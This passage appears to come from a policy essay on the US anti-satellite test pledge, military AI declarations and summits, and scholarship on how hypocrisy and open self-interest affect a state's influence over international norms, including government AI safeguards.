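By early December 2022, nine countries had followed: Canada, New Zealand, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Switzerland, Australia and France (Breaking Defense, *US call for halting kinetic anti-satellite tests gets boost from UN vote*, 2022). All but neutral Switzerland were American allies or close partners. Secure World Foundation's *Multilateral Space Security Initiatives* (2023, since updated) counts 37 by 5 November 2024, or 38 with the United States. The Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome* (October 2026) still puts the number at about three dozen. Growth seems to have stalled at a fifth of UN members, 27 states short of the one-third mark.

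Only the United States, Russia, China and India had destroyed satellites in such tests, and of these only the United States has made the pledge. The other countries that joined promised not to start tests they had never conducted. France pointed this out when it welcomed the American announcement.

The idea won much more support at the United Nations, where 155 states voted on 7 December 2022 for a resolution calling on all countries to make the commitment. Nine voted against and nine abstained. The UN General Assembly's roll call for *Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing* (2022) lists Russia and China among the nine opponents, along with Iran, Syria and Cuba. India and Pakistan abstained. But a yes vote did not bind a state to the pledge, and at least 117 of the 155 have not made it.

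The American pledge's following looks less impressive beside that of a rival Russian pledge. In 2004 Russia promised not to be the first to place weapons in space and invited other countries to do the same. By October 2025, 37 countries had made that pledge. The Secure World Foundation says that the Soviet Union put more than a dozen weapons in orbit between 1963 and 1982, and that Russia may have tested others since 2017. The Lowy Institute article argues that each side offers binding rules only where it gives up little that it values. The American pledge restrains the kind of missile test that Russia and China have carried out, while Russia and China want to ban weapons in orbit, where the United States plans to put missile interceptors.

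Even a long period without another test would not prove that the pledge had worked. Kimball's account lists no missile test that destroyed a satellite between the American one in 2008 and India's in 2019, and no such pledge existed during those years. The missiles also have limited military value because the debris threatens the attacker's own satellites and everyone can see who fired, so states have good reason to use other methods. According to Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026), the only anti-satellite weapons in use in current wars are non-destructive ones, such as jammers.

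The United States has since largely stopped promoting the pledge. In July 2026 its delegate gave a UN working group seven proposals for responsible behaviour in space and left the pledge out. In September the US Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, said for the first time that the country had weapons in orbit, as Arms Control Today reported in *Pentagon Acknowledges Space Weapons* (2026). This makes the pledge look less significant, although it doesn't break it, because the pledge is about missile tests. In December Arete News' *U.S. and Chinese space weapons tests raise arms control stakes* (2026) described a new phase of military rivalry in orbit.

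### Military AI: one American declaration and three summits

The United States tried a similar approach with military AI. In February 2023, at a summit in The Hague, it proposed what became the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. The declaration calls for military AI to comply with international law and to be used within "a responsible human chain of command and control". It also covers testing, staff training, safeguards and bias, according to the summary in AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023). The Pentagon had required human judgment over the use of force since 2012, so the United States was largely asking others to accept standards it already claimed to meet.

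On 1 November 2023 Harris announced that 32 states had endorsed the declaration (Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*). Later that month the number reached 47 (Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*). China and Russia were not among them.

The summit in The Hague also produced its own statement, which is easy to confuse with the American declaration. The Netherlands and South Korea started this series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), and each summit has ended with a separate text that is not legally binding.

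| Text | Date | Support | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-led Political Declaration | Proposed February 2023, issued November 2023 | 47 states by the end of November 2023 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| "Call to Action", The Hague summit | February 2023 | More than 50 countries | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| "Blueprint for Action", Seoul summit | September 2024 | About 60 countries | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
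| "Pathways to Action", A Coruña summit | February 2026 | 35 of 85 states at the close, 40 by late February | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

So China signed one of these texts alongside its main rival, the United States, but dropped out in 2024 even though the United States was still taking part. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports a Chinese analyst's explanation for China's refusal in 2026. He argues that terms such as "responsible use" are vague, that nothing in the text offsets the advantages of states that developed the technology early, and that China fears the framework could entrench Western dominance. If he is right, Chinese officials objected more to who would gain from the rules than to American conduct.

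In 2026 many other governments held back too. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singaporean research institute, counts 40 endorsements by late February, against more than 60 for the Seoul text. Some of America's friends may have followed its lead, but other things had changed as well. Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries reluctant to sign joint agreements (Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026)). The text was also more concrete than the earlier ones, which made some governments uneasy, according to Free Press Journal's *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens*. That suggests some governments had supported the earlier texts because they committed them to very little.

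The American declaration's current status is unclear. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin note in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, that a UN report of June 2025 still listed it among current initiatives on military AI. But the United States has turned against wider efforts of this kind. It voted for a UN resolution on military AI in 2024 and then against a similar one in December 2025, which passed by 167 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions. Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi also voted against it. Explaining its vote, the United States said it would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI".

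### Can allies isolate the rest?

Supporters of the satellite pledge reply that it can be useful even if it doesn't win over Russia or China. Victoria Samson and Brian Weeden argue in the Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral* that it changed the diplomatic balance. For years Russia and China had promoted a draft treaty against weapons in space, and most developing countries tended to take their side. The United States opposed the treaty without proposing an alternative, so it was often on the defensive. After the pledge, Russia and China were on the losing side of a major vote. Samson and Weeden work for the Secure World Foundation, which supports the pledge, but the roll call supports their argument, since Brazil, Egypt, Indonesia and South Africa all voted for the resolution.

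The worked example also suggests why isolation might hurt. If a rule demands little, a state that refuses it invites suspicion. But Russia and China can explain their refusal here without admitting that they want to blow up more satellites. At the UN talks in July 2026, some states argued that a ban on tests is too narrow because it leaves out the development and use of anti-satellite weapons, as well as weapons based in space. A government persuaded by this argument need not think worse of the states that refused.

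Promises from allies also have some value in themselves. The Secure World Foundation tracks the anti-satellite capabilities of 13 countries, including six of the first nine to join the pledge (Australia, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom). Some of these six could probably develop an anti-satellite missile. If the pledge makes that less likely, it has prevented new tests, even though it has not changed what countries that already test do.

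So far, though, isolation has not changed the two main opponents' positions. A UN working group on space threats ended in 2023 without agreement, largely because of Russian objections, and in April 2024 Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution that reaffirmed the existing treaty on outer space. India is more likely to join. It abstained instead of voting no, and American officials were trying to persuade it. If India made the pledge, it would be the first state that had carried out such a test to follow the American example.

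The United States has put itself in the minority on military AI, and its allies have carried on without it. Canada, France, Germany and the United Kingdom were among the 66 co-sponsors of the resolution that Washington opposed in December 2025, and China neither voted against it nor abstained. The resolution led to the Geneva meeting of June 2026, which the United States did not attend. The participants largely agreed that more talks would be useful but reached no consensus on what militaries should do, and Russia rejected any binding measure.

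## What a government loses when its conduct contradicts its advice

In 2023 American diplomats asked other countries to accept safeguards for military AI. In June 2026 they did not attend a meeting of UN members in Geneva on the subject. This could be hypocrisy, as critics might say, or a new administration openly pursuing a different policy. Hypocrisy and an open change of policy may damage a country in different ways.

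### What counts as hypocrisy

People often say one thing and do another without being hypocrites. Millar (2024), in *Limitations of hypocrisy as a strategy of critique in international politics*, gives the example of agreeing to a Tuesday deadline and finishing the work on Friday. This isn't hypocrisy, because agreeing to a deadline makes no claim to virtue. Like Martha Finnemore, one of the two scholars who developed the norm life cycle, Millar reserves the word for conduct that contradicts a claim to moral value. We resent hypocrites because they pretend to be better than they are. A state can be hypocritical by breaking its own principles or by condemning others for something it also does. The second is usually called a double standard.

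Suppose a government urges other countries to test fraud-detection software for bias before using it. If its own welfare ministry misses a testing deadline, the government has been inconsistent. If ministers keep presenting the ministry as a model, the government is being hypocritical. If a new government repeals the rule and stops recommending it, the country has changed its policy. A published exemption for intelligence agencies isn't hypocritical either, since it deceives nobody, but it would be a double standard if the government expected foreign intelligence agencies to do the testing.

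Finnemore and Henry Farrell, also a political scientist, add in *Trump's No Hypocrite* that hypocrisy requires some self-awareness, so they call President Trump inconsistent but not hypocritical. This condition is hard to apply to a government, because diplomats who recommend a safeguard may believe that their government's agencies follow it while officials in those agencies know that they don't. Farrell and Finnemore had themselves written in 2013 that American hypocrisy worked well because most politicians did not notice it. For states, it makes more sense to compare what a government claims about its conduct with what its agencies do, without asking whether any official meant to deceive.

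### Why a dominant state can hardly avoid it

Finnemore (2008), in *Legitimacy, Hypocrisy, and the Social Structure of Unipolarity*, asks why a state much stronger than all others often fails to get its way. Her answer begins with legitimacy, since the dominant state can use its power effectively only if others accept that power as rightful. Because only they can grant this acceptance, they have some influence over the dominant state. Dominant states commonly seek acceptance by working through laws and international institutions, but these develop rules and purposes of their own that are hard for the dominant state to control.

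Sooner or later, a rule that a state professes will conflict with something the state wants. Openly rejecting the rule would damage the legitimacy the state has worked for, so it is tempted to break the rule while still professing it. American officials, for example, urged other countries not to acquire nuclear weapons but tacitly accepted Israel's.

Finnemore thinks a limited amount of such hypocrisy can help a state reconcile its ideals with its interests, but that unrestrained hypocrisy undermines the legitimacy of its power. She doesn't offer a way to tell in advance when a state has gone too far.

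Other scholars see hypocrisy as a normal way of running any large organisation. The sociologist Nils Brunsson, whose work Millar describes, developed this idea by studying Swedish local government. Organisations can't meet all the demands they face, so they satisfy some with words and others with action. A government is in this position if its digital ministry wants every AI system tested and its police want a new tool next week. Publishing a strict rule and enforcing it loosely would keep both fairly happy.

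Finnemore's argument is about a single dominant state, but smaller countries may have more at stake in one respect. Canada can't make foreign governments adopt its impact assessment, so any influence it has abroad depends on its reputation there. If it came out that Canadian departments secretly ignored the assessment, Canada would have little else to persuade those governments with.

### The dispute over the Snowden leaks

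Farrell and Finnemore applied this reasoning to leaks in *The End of Hypocrisy*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay that Farrell (2013) reproduced in *Hypocrisy (Is The Greatest Luxury)*. They argued that the United States had suffered little for its hypocrisy because other governments had good reasons to ignore it. Allies benefited from the international order Washington maintained, and a country that complained in public risked retaliation. China and Russia did complain, but few people admired their purer policies.

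Chelsea Manning, an army private, gave hundreds of thousands of classified American cables to WikiLeaks, and Edward Snowden, a former National Security Agency (NSA) analyst, revealed American spying programmes. Experts had already suspected most of what Snowden disclosed, but Farrell and Finnemore thought that official documents made it much harder for allies to ignore American conduct and easier for adversaries to justify their own.

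Farrell and Finnemore's main example was computer hacking. American officials had been preparing a public campaign against Chinese hacking while their government secretly hacked Chinese targets. Chinese officials knew this but had kept quiet to protect relations between the two countries. Once Snowden's documents confirmed the American hacking, silence would have looked weak, and a Chinese defence ministry spokesperson publicly accused the United States of hypocrisy. Farrell and Finnemore wrote that Washington had been forced to abandon its campaign. If so, it was not for long, because in May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies.

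*More on US hypocrisy* (Farrell 2014) includes a rebuttal by Michael Cohen of the Century Foundation, a think tank, and a reply to it. Cohen denied that the leaks showed much hypocrisy. Manning's cables mostly showed American officials saying the same things in private as in public, and the NSA stated on its website that it collected foreign intelligence. Other governments were hypocritical too. France, for example, protested about the collection of millions of French phone records, and the *Wall Street Journal* then reported that French agencies had gathered the records and handed them over.

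Cohen's more important objection was that even real hypocrisy changes little. After 2001 the United States tortured prisoners and invaded Iraq, and its closest alliances survived. Other countries work with Washington because they need it. Germany was angry that the NSA had bugged Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone, but it was not going to leave NATO.

Farrell and Finnemore replied that foreign leaders might want to carry on as before but that their voters might not let them. They argued that Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, would have preferred to ignore American spying on the state oil company, but that public anger led her to scale back relations and propose keeping Brazilians' data in the country. In a comment under the reply, Farrell called this a "causal bet" on the public in at least some countries and accepted that others could reasonably bet the other way.

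About a decade later, Drezner concluded in *Hypocrisy and Cynicism in World Politics* that the two had exaggerated the damage. One reason he gives is that American politicians can admit past mistakes and promise to do better, and foreigners notice when the American public disapproves. But he also thinks the war in Gaza made American hypocrisy much easier to point out, and that Russian and Chinese propaganda about it contained some truth.

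The two sides were partly looking for different consequences. Cohen looked for broken alliances, while Farrell and Finnemore expected resistance on particular matters, such as sharing data. Such resistance is more relevant to AI. If an American agency failed to test its software, officials abroad might stop asking Americans for advice on testing, but no country would leave NATO over it.

### How Americans react to the charge

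The clearest experimental evidence is about whataboutism, in which an accused government replies that its accuser does the same. When the United States and the EU condemned Belarus in 2021 for diverting an airliner to arrest a dissident, Russia's foreign ministry brought up the Bolivian president's plane, which was made to land in Vienna in 2013 because American officials wrongly believed that Edward Snowden was on board.

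The political scientists Chow and Levin tested this tactic on 2,452 American adults in August and September 2021. Each participant read about two invented events set in 2027. In one, a foreign government secretly gave 60 million dollars to an opposition candidate in France's presidential election. In the other, a government held refugees in overcrowded centres, amid reports of violence and sexual assault by guards, and planned to deport them. In both, an American spokesperson condemned the government and promised to punish it.

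Chow and Levin randomly chose Russia, Turkey or Germany as the offender and varied its response. Some participants read that the country had declined to comment, and others that it had denied wrongdoing. The rest read one of three counter-accusations and were told that independent fact-checkers had confirmed it. The table shows by how many percentage points each counter-accusation lowered support for the American position, compared with no comment.

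| Counter-accusation | Example | Fall in approval of US behaviour | Fall in support for sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent and similar | US interference in foreign elections since 2000 | 18 | 10 |
| Old and similar | US interference in foreign elections from 1946 to 1959 | 13 | 9 |
| Unrelated | US torture of suspected terrorists | 7 | No significant fall |

So a government that behaved badly decades ago still loses some approval for it, but less. It made little difference who raised the charge. Approval fell by 21 points when the accuser was Russia and by 22 when it was Germany. The falls were smaller for Turkey, perhaps because participants already knew about its role in the Syrian refugee crisis. Chow and Levin had expected a friendly country to be more persuasive. They suggest that the accuser matters little because people learn something about their own country from the charge, and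 can judge it without trusting the accuser.

To find out why approval fell, Chow and Levin asked participants whether the American criticism reflected a genuine commitment, whether the United States was the best country to police such behaviour, and whether the two countries were morally equivalent. They then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the fall in approval came through each belief. Doubts about American sincerity accounted for nearly 32 per cent, doubts about whether the United States was best placed to police the behaviour for 12 per cent, and moral equivalence for 5 per cent. These estimates depend on assumptions about how the beliefs are related, but participants' written answers, such as "Do as I say not as I do," also pointed to hypocrisy.

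In January 2022 Chow and Levin repeated the experiment with 3,200 adults and added a reply from the American government, which dismissed the charge as a distraction, admitted fault and promised or described reforms, or defended its record. None of these replies significantly changed approval in the election story. In the refugee story, admitting fault recovered 11 points of approval, and citing America's humanitarian aid and record of resettling refugees recovered eight, but dismissing the charge did not help. An agency that had ignored its own AI safeguards would therefore probably do better to explain what it had fixed than to dismiss the criticism.

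The experiments measure whether Americans support their own government when it criticises and punishes others, not whether other states reject the norm. Participants also reacted to short, invented stories, none of them about AI. Still, domestic support matters to the spread of norms, because a government will find it harder to put pressure on others if its own voters think it has no right to censure anyone.

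### What foreign audiences conclude

When a government breaks a norm it promotes, people abroad can come to value the norm more while thinking less of that government. In *Call Me By Your Name*, Gruffydd-Jones (2025) studied how news of racial discrimination in the United States affected people in China, where the authorities heavily censor discussion of the country's own minorities. China's state media regularly report on American racism. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, published almost twice as many stories about it in the four weeks after the United States criticised human rights in China as it did at other times.

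In 2018 Gruffydd-Jones gave 409 people in China a paragraph either about minorities around the world or about discrimination against minorities in the United States. Those who read about American discrimination were more willing to support protections for minorities in China, by 0.14 points on a four-point scale. They also rated discrimination in China as more serious, by about five points out of 100, though this result fell just short of statistical significance. In a second experiment, with 974 people in 2019, the share of participants with a negative view of the United States rose from 59 to 69 per cent, a benefit to the Chinese authorities. Gruffydd-Jones concludes from the two experiments that news of American discrimination worsened participants' view of the United States and improved their view of their own country, but also increased their support for minority rights.

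Something similar happened outside the laboratory during the Shanghai lockdown of April 2022. Chinese officials promoted a hashtag about America's human rights "deficit", which received more than 580 million views in one night, and many users turned it into a protest against restrictions in China.

The effect depends on the norm. Racial equality is a strong norm that the United States does not openly dispute, and Chinese coverage of American racism was uniformly critical. Gruffydd-Jones accepts that people may react differently where the local media excuse a violation. Testing government software for bias is a much newer norm, and a reader who learned that an American agency had skipped it might be shocked, or might conclude that serious governments don't bother with it.

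There is less evidence about what governments do. Gruffydd-Jones cites research by Schmidt and Sikkink on American torture after 2001, which found that human rights worsened in countries that had joined US-led counterterrorism programmes. Other governments publicly repeated their commitment to the ban on torture. This suggests that a powerful state's violations do most harm among its partners, but these partners may have been responding to American requests or help as much as to the American example.

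Opinion polls show that many people outside the West don't see the United States as a country that keeps the rules. Eisentraut (2024), in *Standard Deviation*, a Munich Security Conference report, describes a July 2024 survey in nine large countries, including Brazil, India, Indonesia and Nigeria. In most of them, more people thought the United States frequently violated international rules than thought so of China. In Indonesia, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, the United States also did worse than Russia. But 68 per cent of those surveyed thought a good leader criticises even allies that depart from international principles, so they had not given up on rules. The survey can't show whether hypocrisy caused the low opinion of the United States.

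Eisentraut also sorts the governments that complain of Western double standards by what they want. One group wants Western states to be more consistent. China and Russia use the complaint to excuse their own violations and to weaken rules they dislike, particularly those about how a government treats its citizens. A third group treats Western hypocrisy as a reason to follow its own interests without claiming any principle. A complaint from the first group suggests that the norm still matters to that government, but the same complaint from Russia might suggest the opposite, so official statements are poor evidence of what a government loses through hypocrisy.

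### Would open self-interest be worse?

Some scholars would rather have a hypocritical great power than one that claims no principles at all. In *The World Will Come to Miss Western Hypocrisy*, Spektor (2026) responds to a speech that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, gave at Davos in January 2026. Carney said that Western countries had long benefited from a rules-based order they knew to be partly false, and that this bargain no longer worked. Spektor, who teaches international relations in São Paulo, accepts this but thinks Carney overlooks what weaker countries lose when powerful ones stop pretending.

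When a state justifies its actions in moral terms, others can use those terms to criticise it. Matias Spektor's examples include American drone strikes, which lawyers, allies and campaigners criticised by citing America's own commitment to due process. Washington responded by developing legal justifications and narrowing its criteria for choosing targets. President Trump, by contrast, often defends his foreign policy simply as a good deal for the United States, so he has no professed principle to betray. In the Carnegie Council interview *Amoral American Power, with Professor Matias Spektor* (2026), Spektor adds that this makes it harder for Congress, the opposition and the press to hold him to account.

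In 2013, Farrell and Finnemore warned that if the United States stopped talking about the common good, other countries would follow its example and defend only their own interests. Later, in *Hypocrisy is a Useful Tool in Foreign Affairs*, they described hypocrisy as a middle course between abandoning ideals and refusing to work with any government that does bad things. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2026) makes a related complaint that Western leaders who declare the old order dead may sound honest, but can also be giving up on improving global rules.

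Celso Amorim, a senior Brazilian diplomat, takes the opposite view. According to Spektor, he has said that with Trump "there is no hypocrisy", only a "naked and raw truth" that lets countries negotiate without illusions. This is an advantage for a country strong enough to bargain, but it helps less if a country has nothing to offer.

One of Spektor's examples suggests that written rules may matter more than moral language. In the early 2000s, Brazil challenged American cotton subsidies at the World Trade Organization and won concessions. In 2025, when Trump imposed tariffs over the prosecution of Brazil's former president, Brazil looked for other trading partners instead, and the dispute eased only after American companies put pressure on the White House. Spektor contrasts a government that accepted shared rules with one that didn't. But in the cotton case Brazil also had a treaty and a court-like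 procedure, and a foreign government has neither when an American agency ignores its own AI policy.

Millar doubts that accusing a state of hypocrisy does much to strengthen the norm. She agrees with Finnemore that the charge affirms the principle, since it would make no sense if the principle were worthless. But it also turns attention to the accused state's character and away from the people harmed. In a 1954 letter to the *New York Times*, for example, a reader attacked the "Soviet hypocrisy" of joining the treaty against genocide. The reader listed mass killings but complained about the Soviet Union signing a treaty that the reader presumably supported and that the United States did not ratify until 1988. The political theorist Judith Shklar, quoted in a War on the Rocks essay, explains that people make such accusations because it is easier to expose an opponent as a hypocrite than to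 show that he is wrong.

Chow and Levin's results support Millar. In the refugee story, participants who had read a relevant counter-accusation were less likely to write about defending human rights and more likely to write cynically about the American government. The argument had shifted from the refugees in the detention centres to whether Americans were entitled to complain. But Gruffydd-Jones's Chinese participants read about the victims of discrimination, and their support for minority rights rose. A critic who wants to strengthen a norm for government AI would probably do better to describe what happened to someone who wrongly lost benefits than to dwell on the minister's double standards.

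### A safeguard the United States recommended and then neglected

In March 2024, Harris recommended several safeguards to other countries, including a yearly public list of each agency's AI systems. The White House exaggerated when it claimed the same day that it was already leading by example. But the claim can't have misled many foreign officials, because anyone could read in the policy that the main safeguards were not yet compulsory.

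The larger gap appeared in April 2026, when FedScoop found no updated lists from five departments. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution criticised one of them, Homeland Security, but there is no sign that his criticism changed any policy or that a foreign government took it up.

Whether this was hypocrisy depends on whether one judges the country or the administration. The United States had urged other governments to publish such lists and then failed to publish some of its own. But the officials who failed to publish them had not given that advice, and their administration had stopped offering American practice as a model. Similarly, the Pentagon was not pretending to favour stricter limits when it openly demanded that Anthropic accept "any lawful use" of its model. A foreign official weighing American advice may not care about these distinctions, since the next administration could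 abandon that advice too.

Spektor's argument only partly fits this case. If a foreign minister had accused Washington in 2026 of betraying its own example, Washington could have replied that it was no longer setting one. West did not need to appeal to that example, because the administration's own memorandum still required the lists and gave a date. An American critic could therefore hold the government to a written rule even after it had dropped the moral claim. Foreign governments had no such rule to cite, because the memorandum created duties only within the American government.
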